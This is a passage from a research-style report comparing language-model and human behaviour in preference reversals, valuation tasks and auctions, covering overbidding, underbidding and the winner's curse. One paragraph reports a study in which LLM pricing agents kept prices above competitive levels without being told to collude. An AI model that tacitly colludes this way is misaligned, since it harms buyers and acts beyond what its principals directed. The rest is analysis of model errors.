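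Random errors would not favour one direction, however. The second row of the table minus the third gives the average of c − v. At the lowest setting, the models chose the safe gamble 29.4 percentage points more often than they priced it higher. The gap was 20.1 points at the highest setting and 39.4 points in the first experiment of 1971. The comparison is rough because the gambles were different, but the models seem to show a weaker form of the human pattern.

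The main objection to the 2026 experiment is that the model's choices and prices came from separate calls, whereas each student in 1971 gave both. The students' choices and prices conflicted in 45.6% of cases. Pairing those choices and prices at random would have raised this to 50.8%, so combining separate answers can overstate inconsistency, though in that case not by much.

Stable preferences can also produce different rates when choices and prices are subject to different amounts of random error, as O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. Someone who slightly prefers the safe gamble might choose it 90% of the time but price it higher only 60% of the time. If errors are as likely to go one way as the other, both rates must be on the same side of 50%. Rates of 80% and 35% fail this test, but many pairs may pass it even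 when the average gap is 20 points.

The test applies to a single decision maker. A group can fail it even if every member passes, and a language model may behave like a group. Suppose a model answers cautiously in two-thirds of its calls, always choosing the safe gamble and pricing it higher 52% of the time. In the remaining calls it answers boldly, choosing the safe gamble 40% of the time and pricing it higher 1% of the time. Each way of answering passes the test, but the model fails it overall because it chooses the safe gamble 80% of the time and prices it higher only 35% of the time.

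Some evidence suggests that models do mix ways of answering. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people to sacrifice in a car accident. In the accident task, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted such choices better than one noisy ranking. But one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B in three of the four tasks, and none of the tasks involved gambles.

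Researchers could settle more of this by asking a model for its choice and both prices within one session, in varying order. O'Donoghue and colleagues could rule out stable preferences in only about 20% of 323 earlier experiments on people, even under their strictest assumptions. When they used data of this kind, linking each person's choices to that person's valuations, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the groups they analysed. But choices were more cautious than valuations in only about half of the groups.

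### Possible causes

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation, that choosing draws attention to the probability of winning while pricing draws it to the prize, may apply to models. Recent models are cautious when they choose. In the October 2026 results of *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble over an alternative with the same average payoff only 27.8% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 26.4% of the time. When the gamble had the higher average payoff, they took it at least 96% of the time. Risk aversion alone does not explain a reversal, though, because a risk-averse agent should also put a lower price on the risky gamble.

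*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) traces human reversals to the difficulty of comparing options. It found the same pattern with delayed payments, where people tended to choose the earlier payment but put a higher value on the later one. This explanation fits the models' good performance on the dominance checks, where the options are easy to compare, and perhaps also their improvement with more reasoning.

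The models may also have recognized a famous experiment and repeated its result, a problem that sunk-cost studies share. A reversal experiment could help test this by using gambles that don't resemble the classic pairs. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) similarly avoids familiar material by using two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt includes the statement that people prefer, for instance, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, followed by choices in which copying that preference can cost money.

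### Flights, hotels and AI judges

Models also give inconsistent judgments about ordinary purchases. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models short descriptions of what a customer wanted from a flight, apartment or hotel. The models estimated the most the customer would pay for each item and, in separate calls, how much one offer's price would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

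Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $300 for a morning flight that costs $220, and up to $400 for an evening flight that costs $360. The traveller gains $80 from the morning flight and $40 from the evening one, so the evening flight would have to be $40 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model answers that the evening flight could cost $10 more and still be as attractive as the morning one, it has reversed its preference.

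Across 48 such comparisons per model, the two methods gave measurably different amounts in 41.7% of cases for Qwen 3.6 27B and in 77.1% to 87.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Clear reversals were less common, ranging from 2.1% for GPT-5.5 to 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Ford and colleagues averaged 15 answers per question and counted a reversal only if both results exceeded sampling error, so random variation is an unlikely cause. They did not test people, who may be just as inconsistent.

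AI judges, models that grade other models' answers, have a similar problem. *TrustJudge* (2025) found that an answer with a lower score could beat a higher-scoring one in a direct comparison. Scoring answers separately can also hide differences between them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave both answers in many pairs the same score out of 100. In 3,662 of these tied pairs, one answer was better by the reference standard. When GPT-5 compared the answers in those pairs directly, it almost always picked a winner and was right 78.5% of the time.

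### Systems that both recommend and price

Suppose a bicycle dealer uses an agent to recommend which of two auction lots to buy and to set a maximum bid for each. In one call, the agent recommends the lot containing ordinary bicycles, which will almost certainly resell at a small profit. In another, it sets a higher maximum for the other lot, which might contain a valuable vintage frame. The dealer could then lose the recommended lot because the bid was too low, or overpay for the other one. The problem may be smaller for bids, because the 2026 experiment measured selling prices and people made fewer reversals with buying prices.

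In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking per topic predicted 94.4% of new choices by seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. But a model that chooses consistently may still set prices that don't match its choices. Even at the highest reasoning setting, 30.7% inconsistency remained in the 2026 experiment.

A safer design uses one valuation for both tasks. The agent estimates the probabilities and payoffs once, and ordinary software then calculates what each lot is worth to the dealer, including any allowance for risk. The recommendation and the maximum bid both come from that figure, so they cannot contradict each other, but an error in the estimate will affect both. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model's valuations against the judgements of real people where possible.

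## Overbidding and underbidding in private-value auctions

In a private-value auction, the agent knows exactly what the item is worth to its principal, so a poor bid must come from how it turns that value into a bid. The best bid depends on the rule that sets what the winner pays.

### When the winner pays its own bid

Suppose n bidders compete in a first-price auction, and each one's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, M. An agent with value v gains v − b if it wins with a bid of b. If every rival bids the same share k of its value, the agent outbids any one of them with probability b / (kM). It has to outbid all n − 1 of them, so its average profit is

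(v − b) × (b / (kM))^(n − 1).

Since k and M don't depend on the agent's bid, the best bid is the one that maximizes (v − b) × b^(n − 1). Setting the derivative to zero gives

(n − 1) × (v − b) = b, or b = (n − 1)v / n.

With three bidders, that is two-thirds of the value. It is an equilibrium for all three to follow this rule.

In an auction with three bidders whose values range from $0 to $49, the best bid for an agent with a value of $30 is $20. That bid wins about 37% of the time and earns $10 per win, for an average profit of $3.75 per auction. A bid of $26 wins 63% of the time but earns only $4 per win, for an average of $2.53, about a third less.

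The best bid does not depend on the fraction k of their values that the rivals bid, as long as the best bid is no higher than the rivals' highest possible bid. If the two rivals bid 82% of their values, the agent's average profit falls to $2.48, but its best bid is still $20. The benchmark is therefore more robust than equilibrium play in the ultimatum game, which fails against people who reject low offers.

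The benchmark assumes that every dollar matters equally. For a principal whose utility is the square root of the profit, the best bid is four-fifths of the value, or $24. A bid somewhat above two-thirds of the value can therefore reflect either a mistake or caution.

### When the winner pays the second-highest bid

In a second-price auction, the agent should bid its value. Suppose the value is again $30. Bidding $26 instead changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $26 and $30, and the agent then misses an item it could have bought for less than $30. Bidding $34 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $30 and $34, and the agent then pays more than the item is worth. Bidding $30 is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do and however the principal feels about risk.

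If the two rivals also bid their values in the second-price auction, the agent earns $3.75 on average, the same as in the first-price auction. Small mistakes cost little. A bid of $26 costs $0.18 on average and a bid of $34 costs $0.22, while a bid that is $4 too high in the first-price auction costs $0.51. Larger mistakes cost disproportionately more, with a second-price bid of $20 costing $0.97.

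### Five models and reconstructed human bids

In *Learning from Synthetic Labs* (2025, revised September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions with five models. In the main experiments, three copies of the same model bid against one another for a prize that each valued at between $0 and $49. Each bidder could bid once and was told to maximize its expected profit.

Shah and colleagues measured the average distance between a bid and the benchmark, as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. In the first-price auction, the average benchmark bid is about $16.33, so a deviation of 27.6% means bids were off by about $4.50 on average. In the second-price auction, the average benchmark bid is $24.50, so a deviation of 8.7% means they were off by about $2.13.

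The human figures are estimates based on experiments by Kagel and Levin (1993), the source for both auctions. Shah and colleagues had the published summary statistics but no individual bids, so they simulated bids that match those statistics. For the second-price auction, the statistics were the shares of bids above value (67%), at value (27%) and below value (6%), and a measure of how closely bids followed values.

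Shah and colleagues repeated the reconstruction 2,000 times with slightly different inputs to estimate the uncertainty left by the published statistics. In 95% of the repetitions, the human deviation was between 22.3% and 27.3% for the first-price auction and between 4.5% and 6.8% for the second-price auction. Because these ranges reflect uncertainty about the reconstruction and do not measure how much people differ, the team ran no significance tests against them.

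In the table, an error is a bid more than 2% away from the benchmark. For people in the second-price auction, an error is any bid that differs from the bidder's value.

| Bidder | First-price deviation | Errors that were overbids | Second-price deviation | Errors that were overbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (reconstructed) | 24.8% | 68% | 5.6% | 92% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 27.6% | 86% | 8.7% | 19% |
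| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 24.1% | 98% | 9.7% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 27.1% | 90% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2% | 18% | 54.9% | 6% |
| GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | 0.1% | no errors | 0.2% | one error, an underbid |

GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model of the five, bid almost exactly in line with theory. Llama 3 8B, a small model, bid far from the theoretical prediction in both auctions. The other three bid much like people in the first-price auction, but the resemblance is partly coincidental.

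Kagel and Levin's auctions had five bidders, so the best first-price bid was four-fifths of the value. Shah and colleagues describe the human bids as essentially equal to value, which is 25% above the best bid. With three bidders, a bid equal to value would be 50% above the best bid. GPT-4o therefore shaded its bids more than people did, even though its percentage deviation from the best bid was similar. In a related experiment in *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), GPT-4o's first-price bids averaged 82% of its value.

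### Low bids in the second-price auction

Most errors people make in second-price auctions are overbids, while four of the five models erred mostly or entirely by bidding too low. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to overbid, as people do. An agent that underbids never pays more than an item is worth to its principal, but it loses some items worth buying. An agent that overbids wins more often and sometimes takes a loss.

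Risk aversion could explain why GPT-4o bid too high in the first-price auction, since its bids of 82% of value were close to the 80% that is optimal for a bidder with square-root utility. But GPT-4o was instructed to maximize expected profit, so bidding higher to reduce risk would still have gone against the instruction. Risk aversion also cannot explain the low second-price bids, because bidding one's value is optimal in that auction for any attitude to risk.

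A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o used much the same rule of thumb in every auction. Zhu and colleagues found that it bid 88% of its value in both second-price and third-price auctions. In a third-price auction, the winner pays the third-highest bid, and the equilibrium bid is above one's value. Bidding somewhat below value makes sense only in the first-price auction, and the bidders' written plans also suggest that models carried this habit over to the other two formats.

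The typical bidding error in second-price auctions cost the agent little money. For example, an agent that values the item at $30 and faces two rivals who bid their values loses about 5 cents on average by bidding $2 too low. However, Zhu and colleagues also saw bids $10 to $20 away from value, and Llama 3 8B's average error in Shah and colleagues' auctions was about $13.

GPT-4o's deviation in second-price auctions also varied with temperature. It was 8.7% at the main setting of 0.5, but 14.8% at 0.1 and 12.9% at 1.0. Most of GPT-4o's errors were underbids at all three settings, so the direction of the deviation is more reliable than its size.

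GPT-4o's bidding did not improve with experience. In a separate test, the bidders played 15 rounds and saw all bids and their own profits from earlier rounds. GPT-4o's average first-price deviation was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five. Its second-price deviation went from 12.8% to 14.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. A principal could not count on such an agent to correct its bidding after seeing past results.

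### Clock auctions

A clock auction can use the same payment rule as a second-price auction while making the right strategy easier to see. Suppose an agent values an item at $30 and the price has reached $20. The agent earns nothing if it leaves now, but if it stays and plans to leave at $30, it may earn a profit and can't lose money. It can see this without considering what its rivals might bid.

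Shah and colleagues compared clock and sealed-bid auctions with three bidders. Each bidder's value combined a part common to all three with a part of its own, but the bidder knew the total. Bidders can see when others drop out in an open clock auction but not in a closed one.

| Bidder | Sealed second-price | Open clock | Closed clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (reconstructed) | 9.3% | 3.5% | 5.8% |
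| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.6% | 5.7% | too few bids |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | too few bids | 1.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.4% | no bids | no bids |

GPT-5-mini has no clock auction results because it stated the right strategy immediately and never completed the step-by-step procedure, so Shah and colleagues left it out of the comparison. An agent that did this in a real clock auction would not buy anything.

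The clock-auction figures include only bidders who dropped out, because the winner never reveals how high it would have gone. A bidder willing to overpay is especially likely to win, so the figures could miss some overbidding.

Zhu and colleagues' experiment suggests that this is a minor problem, since no bidder in their clock auctions stayed in once the price was much above its value. They used fully independent values and also found that bids were closer to value in the clock auction than in the sealed one. GPT-4o's average bid rose from $3.30 below value in the sealed auction to $0.50 below in the clock auction. The open model Gemma 3 27B went from $5.30 below to $0.30 below, while Gemini 2.0 Flash improved only from $1.60 to $1.20 below.

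### A change of conclusion

The 2025 version of *Learning from Synthetic Labs* emphasized how closely models resemble people. Its abstract reported that models "agree with the experimental literature in auctions", and the paper suggested that they bid high in first-price auctions because they are risk averse, as people may be. But Shah and colleagues also noted that the models' low bids in second-price auctions had no human counterpart.

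The revised version concludes that models do not replicate human bidding. Their errors usually differ in size from human errors, and in second-price auctions most models err in the opposite direction. The remaining similarity is in which auction formats are harder. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash all did worse in first-price than in second-price auctions, as people do, and did better with a clock wherever there were enough bids to tell. Llama 3 8B did worse in the second-price auction than in the first-price one, and GPT-5-mini made too few errors for a meaningful ranking.

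Shah and colleagues recommend screening auction designs with language models first, then running experiments with people. Their GPT-4o experiments cost less than $400, compared with roughly $15,000 for a similar human study.

GPT-5-mini made too few mistakes in private-value auctions to be of much use as a simulated person, but a principal wants a bidding agent that makes few mistakes. This accuracy did not extend to common-value auctions, where the model made substantial errors.

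### Newer models and longer reasoning

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in second-price auctions. With the standard description of the rules, these models' bids differed from their values by about $0.03 on average, compared with $3.20 for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Underbidding in second-price auctions is largely a weakness of older models, although one rewording of the rules caused large errors in Claude Sonnet 5. In clock auctions with independent values, Claude Sonnet 5 dropped out within $0.49 of its value on average, about one step of the clock.

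First-price auctions remain harder for small models, even when they don't have to predict their rivals' bids. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six open reasoning models (4 to 14 billion parameters) a value and a menu of five or seven bids. The menu listed the estimated chance of winning with each bid, as advertising platforms often do, so the models only had to multiply and compare.

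For the agent with a value of $30, such a menu might list $15 with a 21% chance of winning, $20 with 37% and $26 with 63%. The average profits are

- 15 × 0.21 = $3.15
- 10 × 0.37 = $3.70
- 4 × 0.63 = $2.52

and the agent should bid $20.

Khaleti and colleagues based the chances of winning on a simulated advertising market and on the closing prices of eBay auctions for handheld computers, Xbox consoles and Cartier watches. They scored each bid on auctions they had set aside. On the eBay data, picking bids at random earned 71% of the best possible profit, and a calculator that followed the menu earned 98%.

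| Reasoning allowed | Share of the best possible profit |
|---|---|
| None | 72–78% |
| Exactly 768 tokens | 83–95% |
| Up to 4,096 tokens (five models) | 96–98% |

With 768 tokens, the wrong answers cost bidders 7% to 17% of what the calculator's bids earned. These answers tended to be the highest bid on the menu, and choosing that bid accounted for more than half of the loss for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the three Qwen3 models. Khaleti and colleagues shuffled the menus and found that the models were responding to the size of the bid. In the portfolio choices of *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, models responded instead to an option's label or position.

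For every model, most of the loss came after it had written down the value of the best option, so arithmetic was rarely the problem. In one case, Qwen3-4B had correctly ranked the best bid first, but it ran out of tokens while calculating another option and answered with the highest bid. With more tokens, it finished the list and chose correctly.

The chances of winning were known in this experiment, so misjudging rivals does not explain the overbidding. Stable risk aversion might raise bids, but its effect should not mostly disappear when a model has more room to reason.

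The longer reasoning cost at most about one cent per decision, while the best bid was worth at least $1.75 on average in every case. Principals who limit reasoning to save money may therefore lose much more on the bids than they save.

Although a calculator could have made all these decisions, Khaleti and colleagues argue that real bidding agents also have to consider budgets, brand goals and an advertiser's notes, and that a company using another firm's agent often can't replace it. They propose keeping the agent and adding a program that reads the profit figures in its reasoning and flags any bid that conflicts with them. With 768 tokens, the models captured 42–85% of the calculator's advantage on their own, and 84–100% when the calculator's bids replaced the flagged ones.

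### Closing rules and reserve prices

In online auctions, bidders also have to decide when to bid. On eBay, each bidder enters a maximum, and the platform raises the price only as far as needed to keep the highest bidder in front. Suppose an agent values a bicycle at $80. A rival would pay up to $70 but enters only $50 at first and raises its maximum when outbid. If the agent enters $80 early, the rival goes up to $70 and the agent pays about $71. If the agent waits until the last second, the rival has no time to respond and the agent pays about $51.

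Sniping, or bidding at the last minute, depends on a fixed closing time. Amazon extended its early auctions if somebody bid near the end, which gave rivals time to respond, and field studies found much less last-minute bidding on Amazon than on eBay.

Shah and colleagues tested both closing rules with GPT-4o. Three bidders with values from $0 to $99 competed over ten periods, and in the last period they bid without seeing one another's final moves. With a fixed close, the winner last raised its bid in the final period in 19 of 30 auctions (63%). Under the other rule, the auction continued for another period whenever a late bid produced a new leader, and the winner last raised its bid in the last scheduled period in only 2 of 30 auctions (7%).

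The difference matches the pattern on eBay and Amazon, but it concerns only the timing of bids and does not show that the agents earned more by waiting. GPT-4o may also have learned to bid late from the many texts that recommend sniping.

Sellers in second-price auctions can set a reserve price, below which they will not sell. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet set reserve prices for 60 rounds. Bidders' values ranged from 0 to 100 and followed one of two known distributions, one with mostly low values and one with mostly high values.

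With a single bidder, the seller should choose the reserve price r that maximizes r multiplied by the chance that the bidder's value is at least r. The best reserve price is about 42 for the low distribution and 63 for the high one, and it stays the same with more bidders. The models' average reserve prices were between 16 and 23, while people's average was 27.

Yet the models earned 33.0 to 34.5 per round, slightly more than the 32.8 people earned. With several bidders, the second-highest bid usually determines the price, so the reserve rarely matters. The reserve matters more with one bidder from the low distribution, where a reserve of 42 earns about 10.5 on average and a reserve of 20 earns about 8.3. A principal who usually sells to several bidders would miss this mistake by comparing only total profits.

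When the same agents bid against each other repeatedly, low bids may be profitable coordination rather than error, because winners pay less if everyone bids low. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents told to maximize long-run profit kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. They report similar results for first-price auctions.

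## Common-value auctions and the winner's curse

Suppose four bicycle dealers bid for a common-value item, a box of unsorted parts that any of them could resell for $50. They estimate its worth at $36, $47, $54 and $63. If each bids its own estimate in a first-price auction, the dealer who estimated $63 wins the box and loses $13 on it. The estimates average $50, but the winner is the dealer who overestimated the most.

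### The size of the overestimate

Suppose every estimate, or signal, can be wrong by up to $20 in either direction, and all errors are equally likely. The errors of n bidders are then like n random points on a line from −20 to 20. On average, such points divide the line into n + 1 equal pieces of length 40 / (n + 1), and the highest point lies one piece below the top. The highest signal is therefore too high by an average of

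20 − 40 / (n + 1) = 20 × (n − 1) / (n + 1).

The highest signal exceeds the item's value by an average of $10 with three bidders, $12 with four and $15 with seven. If everyone bids their signal in a first-price auction, the winner loses these amounts on average. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest signal, which is on average two pieces below the top of the range, so the average loss is $4 with four bidders and $10 with seven.

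A bidder can avoid the loss by estimating the item's value as if its own signal were the highest. In a first-price auction where the possible values cover a wide range, the equilibrium bid is about $20 below the signal. With four bidders, $12 of that corrects the overestimate and $8 is profit. With seven, the correction is $15 and the profit is $5, so the bid stays about the same.

People rarely avoid the winner's curse at first. *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) describes an early experiment in which people bid for jars of coins. Each jar was worth $8.00, as Thaler (1988) recounts. The average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. According to *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026), the winner's curse also persists when stakes are high and bidders have moderate experience. In one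 experiment it cites, construction managers who bid for contracts in their jobs did no better than students.

### Common-value results for five models

Shah and colleagues followed a design by Kagel and Levin (1986) and had copies of GPT-4o bid against one another. The table shows the winner's average profit in dollars and the share of winners who made money.

| Bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: profitable wins | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: profitable wins |
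|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

In Kagel and Levin's experiment, human winners lost about $1.68 on average with four bidders and $3.68 with seven, so losses grew with competition in both experiments.

GPT-4o bid below its signal, but not by enough to make a profit. If the highest signal won each time, the winner's signal was $12 too high on average with four bidders. The winner paid only $2.54 too much, so it must have bid about $9.50 below its signal. The same calculation gives a reduction of roughly $9 with five, six and seven bidders, even though the overestimate grew with the number of bidders.

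In their main experiments, Shah and colleagues compared five models with people. The percentages below measure deviation from a profit-based benchmark, so they cannot be compared with the percentages for private-value auctions.

| Bidder | First-price deviation | Second-price deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 60.0% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 54.1% | 27.2% |
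| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 59.5% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | 30.2% | 14.8% |

Like people, every model did worse in the first-price auction. GPT-5-mini had the smallest deviations, but its near-perfect bidding with private values did not carry over to common-value auctions, where it also had to estimate what the item was worth.

The exact sizes of the deviations are less reliable than the ranking of the two formats. GPT-4o's first-price deviation was 60.0% at the main temperature setting of 0.5, but smaller samples gave 39.0% at 0.1 and 42.9% at 1.0.

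### A nearly useless signal

These losses may come partly from agents taking their signals at face value, and not only from failing to consider what winning reveals. In the main experiments, the prize was worth between $20 and $29, while a signal could be off by up to $20. A signal of $38 is within $20 of every value in that range, so it rules nothing out and the best estimate is still the midpoint, $24.50. The same is true of any signal from $9 to $40. An agent that takes the $38 at face value would overpay even if it were the only buyer, when buying reveals nothing about the prize's value.

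Bidders had the information they needed to see this, at least in the second-price auctions, because the prompt that Shah and colleagues print for that format gives the range of values and the size of the error. It is less clear whether the auctions with four to seven bidders used the narrow range, since the appendix says only that the environment stayed fixed, and the 2025 version of the paper used values from $20 to $79.

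The results suggest that values came from the narrow range. If values ran from $20 to $79, even the best possible estimate of the true value from the highest of four signals would have an error with a standard deviation of almost $6. In a first-price auction, the standard deviation of the winner's profit would then have to be at least that large, but it was $3.87.

If values ranged only from $20 to $29, most of GPT-4o's loss came from trusting its signal rather than from ignoring what winning reveals. An agent that made only the second error, reading its signal correctly and bidding its estimate in a first-price auction, would lose about $0.60 on average with four bidders and $0.90 with seven. GPT-4o lost $2.54 and $5.55. With seven bidders, winners would have paid about $30 on average for a prize worth at most $29, so capping bids at $29 would have reduced the loss.

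The same doubt applies to GPT-5-mini, because the main experiments did use the narrow range. Some of its 30.2% may also come from an error in the benchmark, if Shah and colleagues scored the models against the first-price formula in the paper's appendix. That formula is meant for signals at least $20 from both ends of the range of values, and a range only $9 wide has no such signals.

### The takeover problem

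Samuelson and Bazerman (1985) devised a problem in which a firm can make one offer for another company and receives no signal about the company's value. The company is worth between $0 and $100 a share under its current owner, with every amount equally likely, and would be worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner knows the current value and accepts any offer above it.

The company is worth $50 on average to its owner and $75 to the buyer, so an offer of $60 looks profitable. But the owner accepts $60 only if the company is worth less than that. The companies that accept are worth $30 on average to their owners and $45 to the buyer, who therefore loses $15. For any offer b, the average company that accepts is worth

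1.5 × b / 2 = 0.75b

to the buyer. Every positive offer loses a quarter of its amount on average when the owner accepts, so the best offer is nothing. The MBA students who first faced the problem mostly offered between $50 and $75, as Collins, in *Bounded awareness*, reports.

*The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009) tested whether mistaken beliefs about the seller's behavior cause the curse. It turned the takeover problem into a one-person choice with no seller, while keeping the link between an offer and the quality of what it buys. Cohen and Li count it among the experiments that trace the winner's curse largely to failures in contingent thinking. In the takeover problem, contingent thinking means asking which companies would accept a given offer before deciding whether to make it.

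Researchers do not seem to have published a test of the takeover problem on language models. A test with the original numbers would be hard to interpret, because the problem is famous and its answer may be in a model's training data. An agent that was merely reluctant to buy would also pass, since the correct bid is zero.

Holt and Sherman (1994) used a variation that avoids both problems. They changed the range of possible values so that neglecting what acceptance reveals leads to offers that are too high in some cases and too low in others. Suppose the company is worth between $50 and $110 to its owner. An offer of p succeeds with probability (p − 50) / 60, and the average company that accepts is worth 0.75 × (50 + p) to the buyer. The average profit is therefore

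((p − 50) / 60) × (37.5 − 0.25p).

This is zero at offers of $50 and $150 and highest halfway between them, at $100. A buyer who ignores what acceptance reveals thinks that the company is worth 1.5 × 80 = $120 whatever the offer, and maximizes

((p − 50) / 60) × (120 − p)

instead. That is highest at $85. The buyer fails to see that a higher offer also attracts better companies, and so offers too little. A cautious agent would get the original problem right and this one wrong, whereas an agent that understood the problem would get both right.

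### The wallet game and partial neglect

Bidders may also account for only part of what winning reveals. Klemperer's 1998 wallet game makes it possible to measure how much they leave out. In a version from *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021), Alice and Bob each have a wallet containing between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. Each knows only their own amount, and they bid for both wallets in a second-price auction.

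Alice has $30. She might add the $50 that Bob has on average and bid $80. But if Bob reasons the same way, Alice wins only when he has less than $30, and in those cases he has $15 on average. So when she wins, she gets an average of $45, pays Bob's average bid of $65, and loses $20.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each bidder bids twice the amount in their own wallet. Alice bids $60, which would be the wallets' total if Bob had the same amount as she does. On average, she still gets $45 when she wins but pays only $30. Bidding more would not help, because she would win additional auctions only when Bob has more than $30, and his bid would then exceed the wallets' total.

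Eyster and Rabin (2005) developed a theory of behaviour between these two extremes, called cursed equilibrium. Each bidder correctly predicts how often rivals will make each bid, but partly overlooks that those bids depend on what the rivals know. A number χ (the Greek letter chi), between 0 and 1, measures the neglect. The bidder acts as if its expected utility were

χ × (expected utility if rivals' bids revealed nothing) + (1 − χ) × (true expected utility).

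In the wallet game, this leads to a bid of

χ × (own amount + 50) + (1 − χ) × (2 × own amount).

| Own amount | Bid with χ = 0 | Bid with χ = 0.5 | Bid with χ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $60 | $70 | $80 |
| $70 | $140 | $130 | $120 |

If both players have a χ of 0.5, Alice loses $2.50 on average when she wins with $30. She would break even at a χ of about 0.43. Neglect below that level reduces her profit without causing a loss, so an experimenter who looked only for losses would miss it.

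The bids with $70 help identify the cause of an error. An agent that neglects what Bob's bid reveals bids too much with $30 and too little with $70, whereas one that is too eager to win bids too much with either amount. Misplaced trust in a noisy signal cannot explain the first pattern, because each player knows exactly what is in their own wallet. People's bids in this game are much closer to those expected under full neglect than to equilibrium.

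Neglect of this kind can also affect investments. In an example by Cohen and Li, conditions are good with probability 3/4, and an informed player joins a venture only if they are. A second player, who does not know the conditions, earns 1 by joining together with the informed player. Joining alone brings a loss of 1 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. Since the informed player stays away only when conditions are bad, joining is worth

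3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −0.5

on average, and the second player should stay out. A fully cursed player ignores why the other might be absent and values joining alone at 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × (−5) = −2. Joining then appears to be worth

3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = 0.25,

so this player joins and loses money on average.

Cohen and Li object that cursed equilibrium assumes players correctly predict how often rivals make each bid but neglect what those bids reveal about rivals' information. These assumptions fit together badly because players need experience to predict the bids, and experienced players should also notice that they keep losing money. In the experiments, neglect is strongest among beginners and fades with a great deal of practice. Cohen and Li therefore keep the neglect and drop the assumption that players predict one another correctly. Their theory, cursed rationalizability, starts with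 all possible actions and repeatedly removes those that a player with this neglect would never choose, given the actions that remain for the others.

Nagel and colleagues (2025) found evidence against the idea that people fall for the winner's curse because they hold false beliefs about their rivals. In their experiment, people bid against computer players that copied those people's own earlier behaviour. People seem instead to have difficulty drawing the right conclusion from a rival's bid. If language models have the same difficulty, telling an agent how its rivals bid may not be enough to correct its bids.

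### Bidding against agents that overbid

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* (2026) reports common-value auctions in which ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid against simulated human bidders, including some that followed the equilibrium strategy. At high signals, both models shaded their bids, but not enough to avoid the winner's curse. At low signals, they did not allow enough for the chance that the signal was an underestimate. Trusting the signal too much would produce both errors, and the narrow range suggests the same explanation for GPT-4o's losses. The errors at high signals lose more money, because an agent with a low signal seldom wins.

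Feedback about earlier auctions made the winner's curse less severe, whereas GPT-4o did not improve after seeing 15 rounds of results in private-value auctions. A loss in a common-value auction may be a clearer warning than a profit that could have been higher. The agent needs a record of past auctions to benefit from this feedback.

The study also found that the equilibrium strategy may not be the best reply to language models, particularly when they bid aggressively. It was even harder to justify with more bidders and greater uncertainty about the value. In the wallet game, for example, suppose Alice has $30 and Bob always bids $50 more than he has. If Alice wins, she gets $30 plus Bob's money and pays Bob's money plus $50, so she loses $20 however much he has. Her equilibrium bid of $60 wins when Bob has less than $10, which costs her $2 per auction on average. She would do better to bid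 less than $50 and never win. If she has $70 instead, she gains $20 whenever she wins, so she should bid more than $150 to be sure of winning, but the equilibrium bid is only $140.

A principal whose agent bids correctly can therefore still lose money when rivals overbid, so it needs an agent that adapts to them. Sellers may welcome overbidding, since cursed bidders raise revenue in ordinary second-price auctions. But Chen, Eden and Wang point out that bidders who lose money may stay away from later auctions. They add that a mobile company that overpays for radio spectrum may go bankrupt and leave its customers without service.

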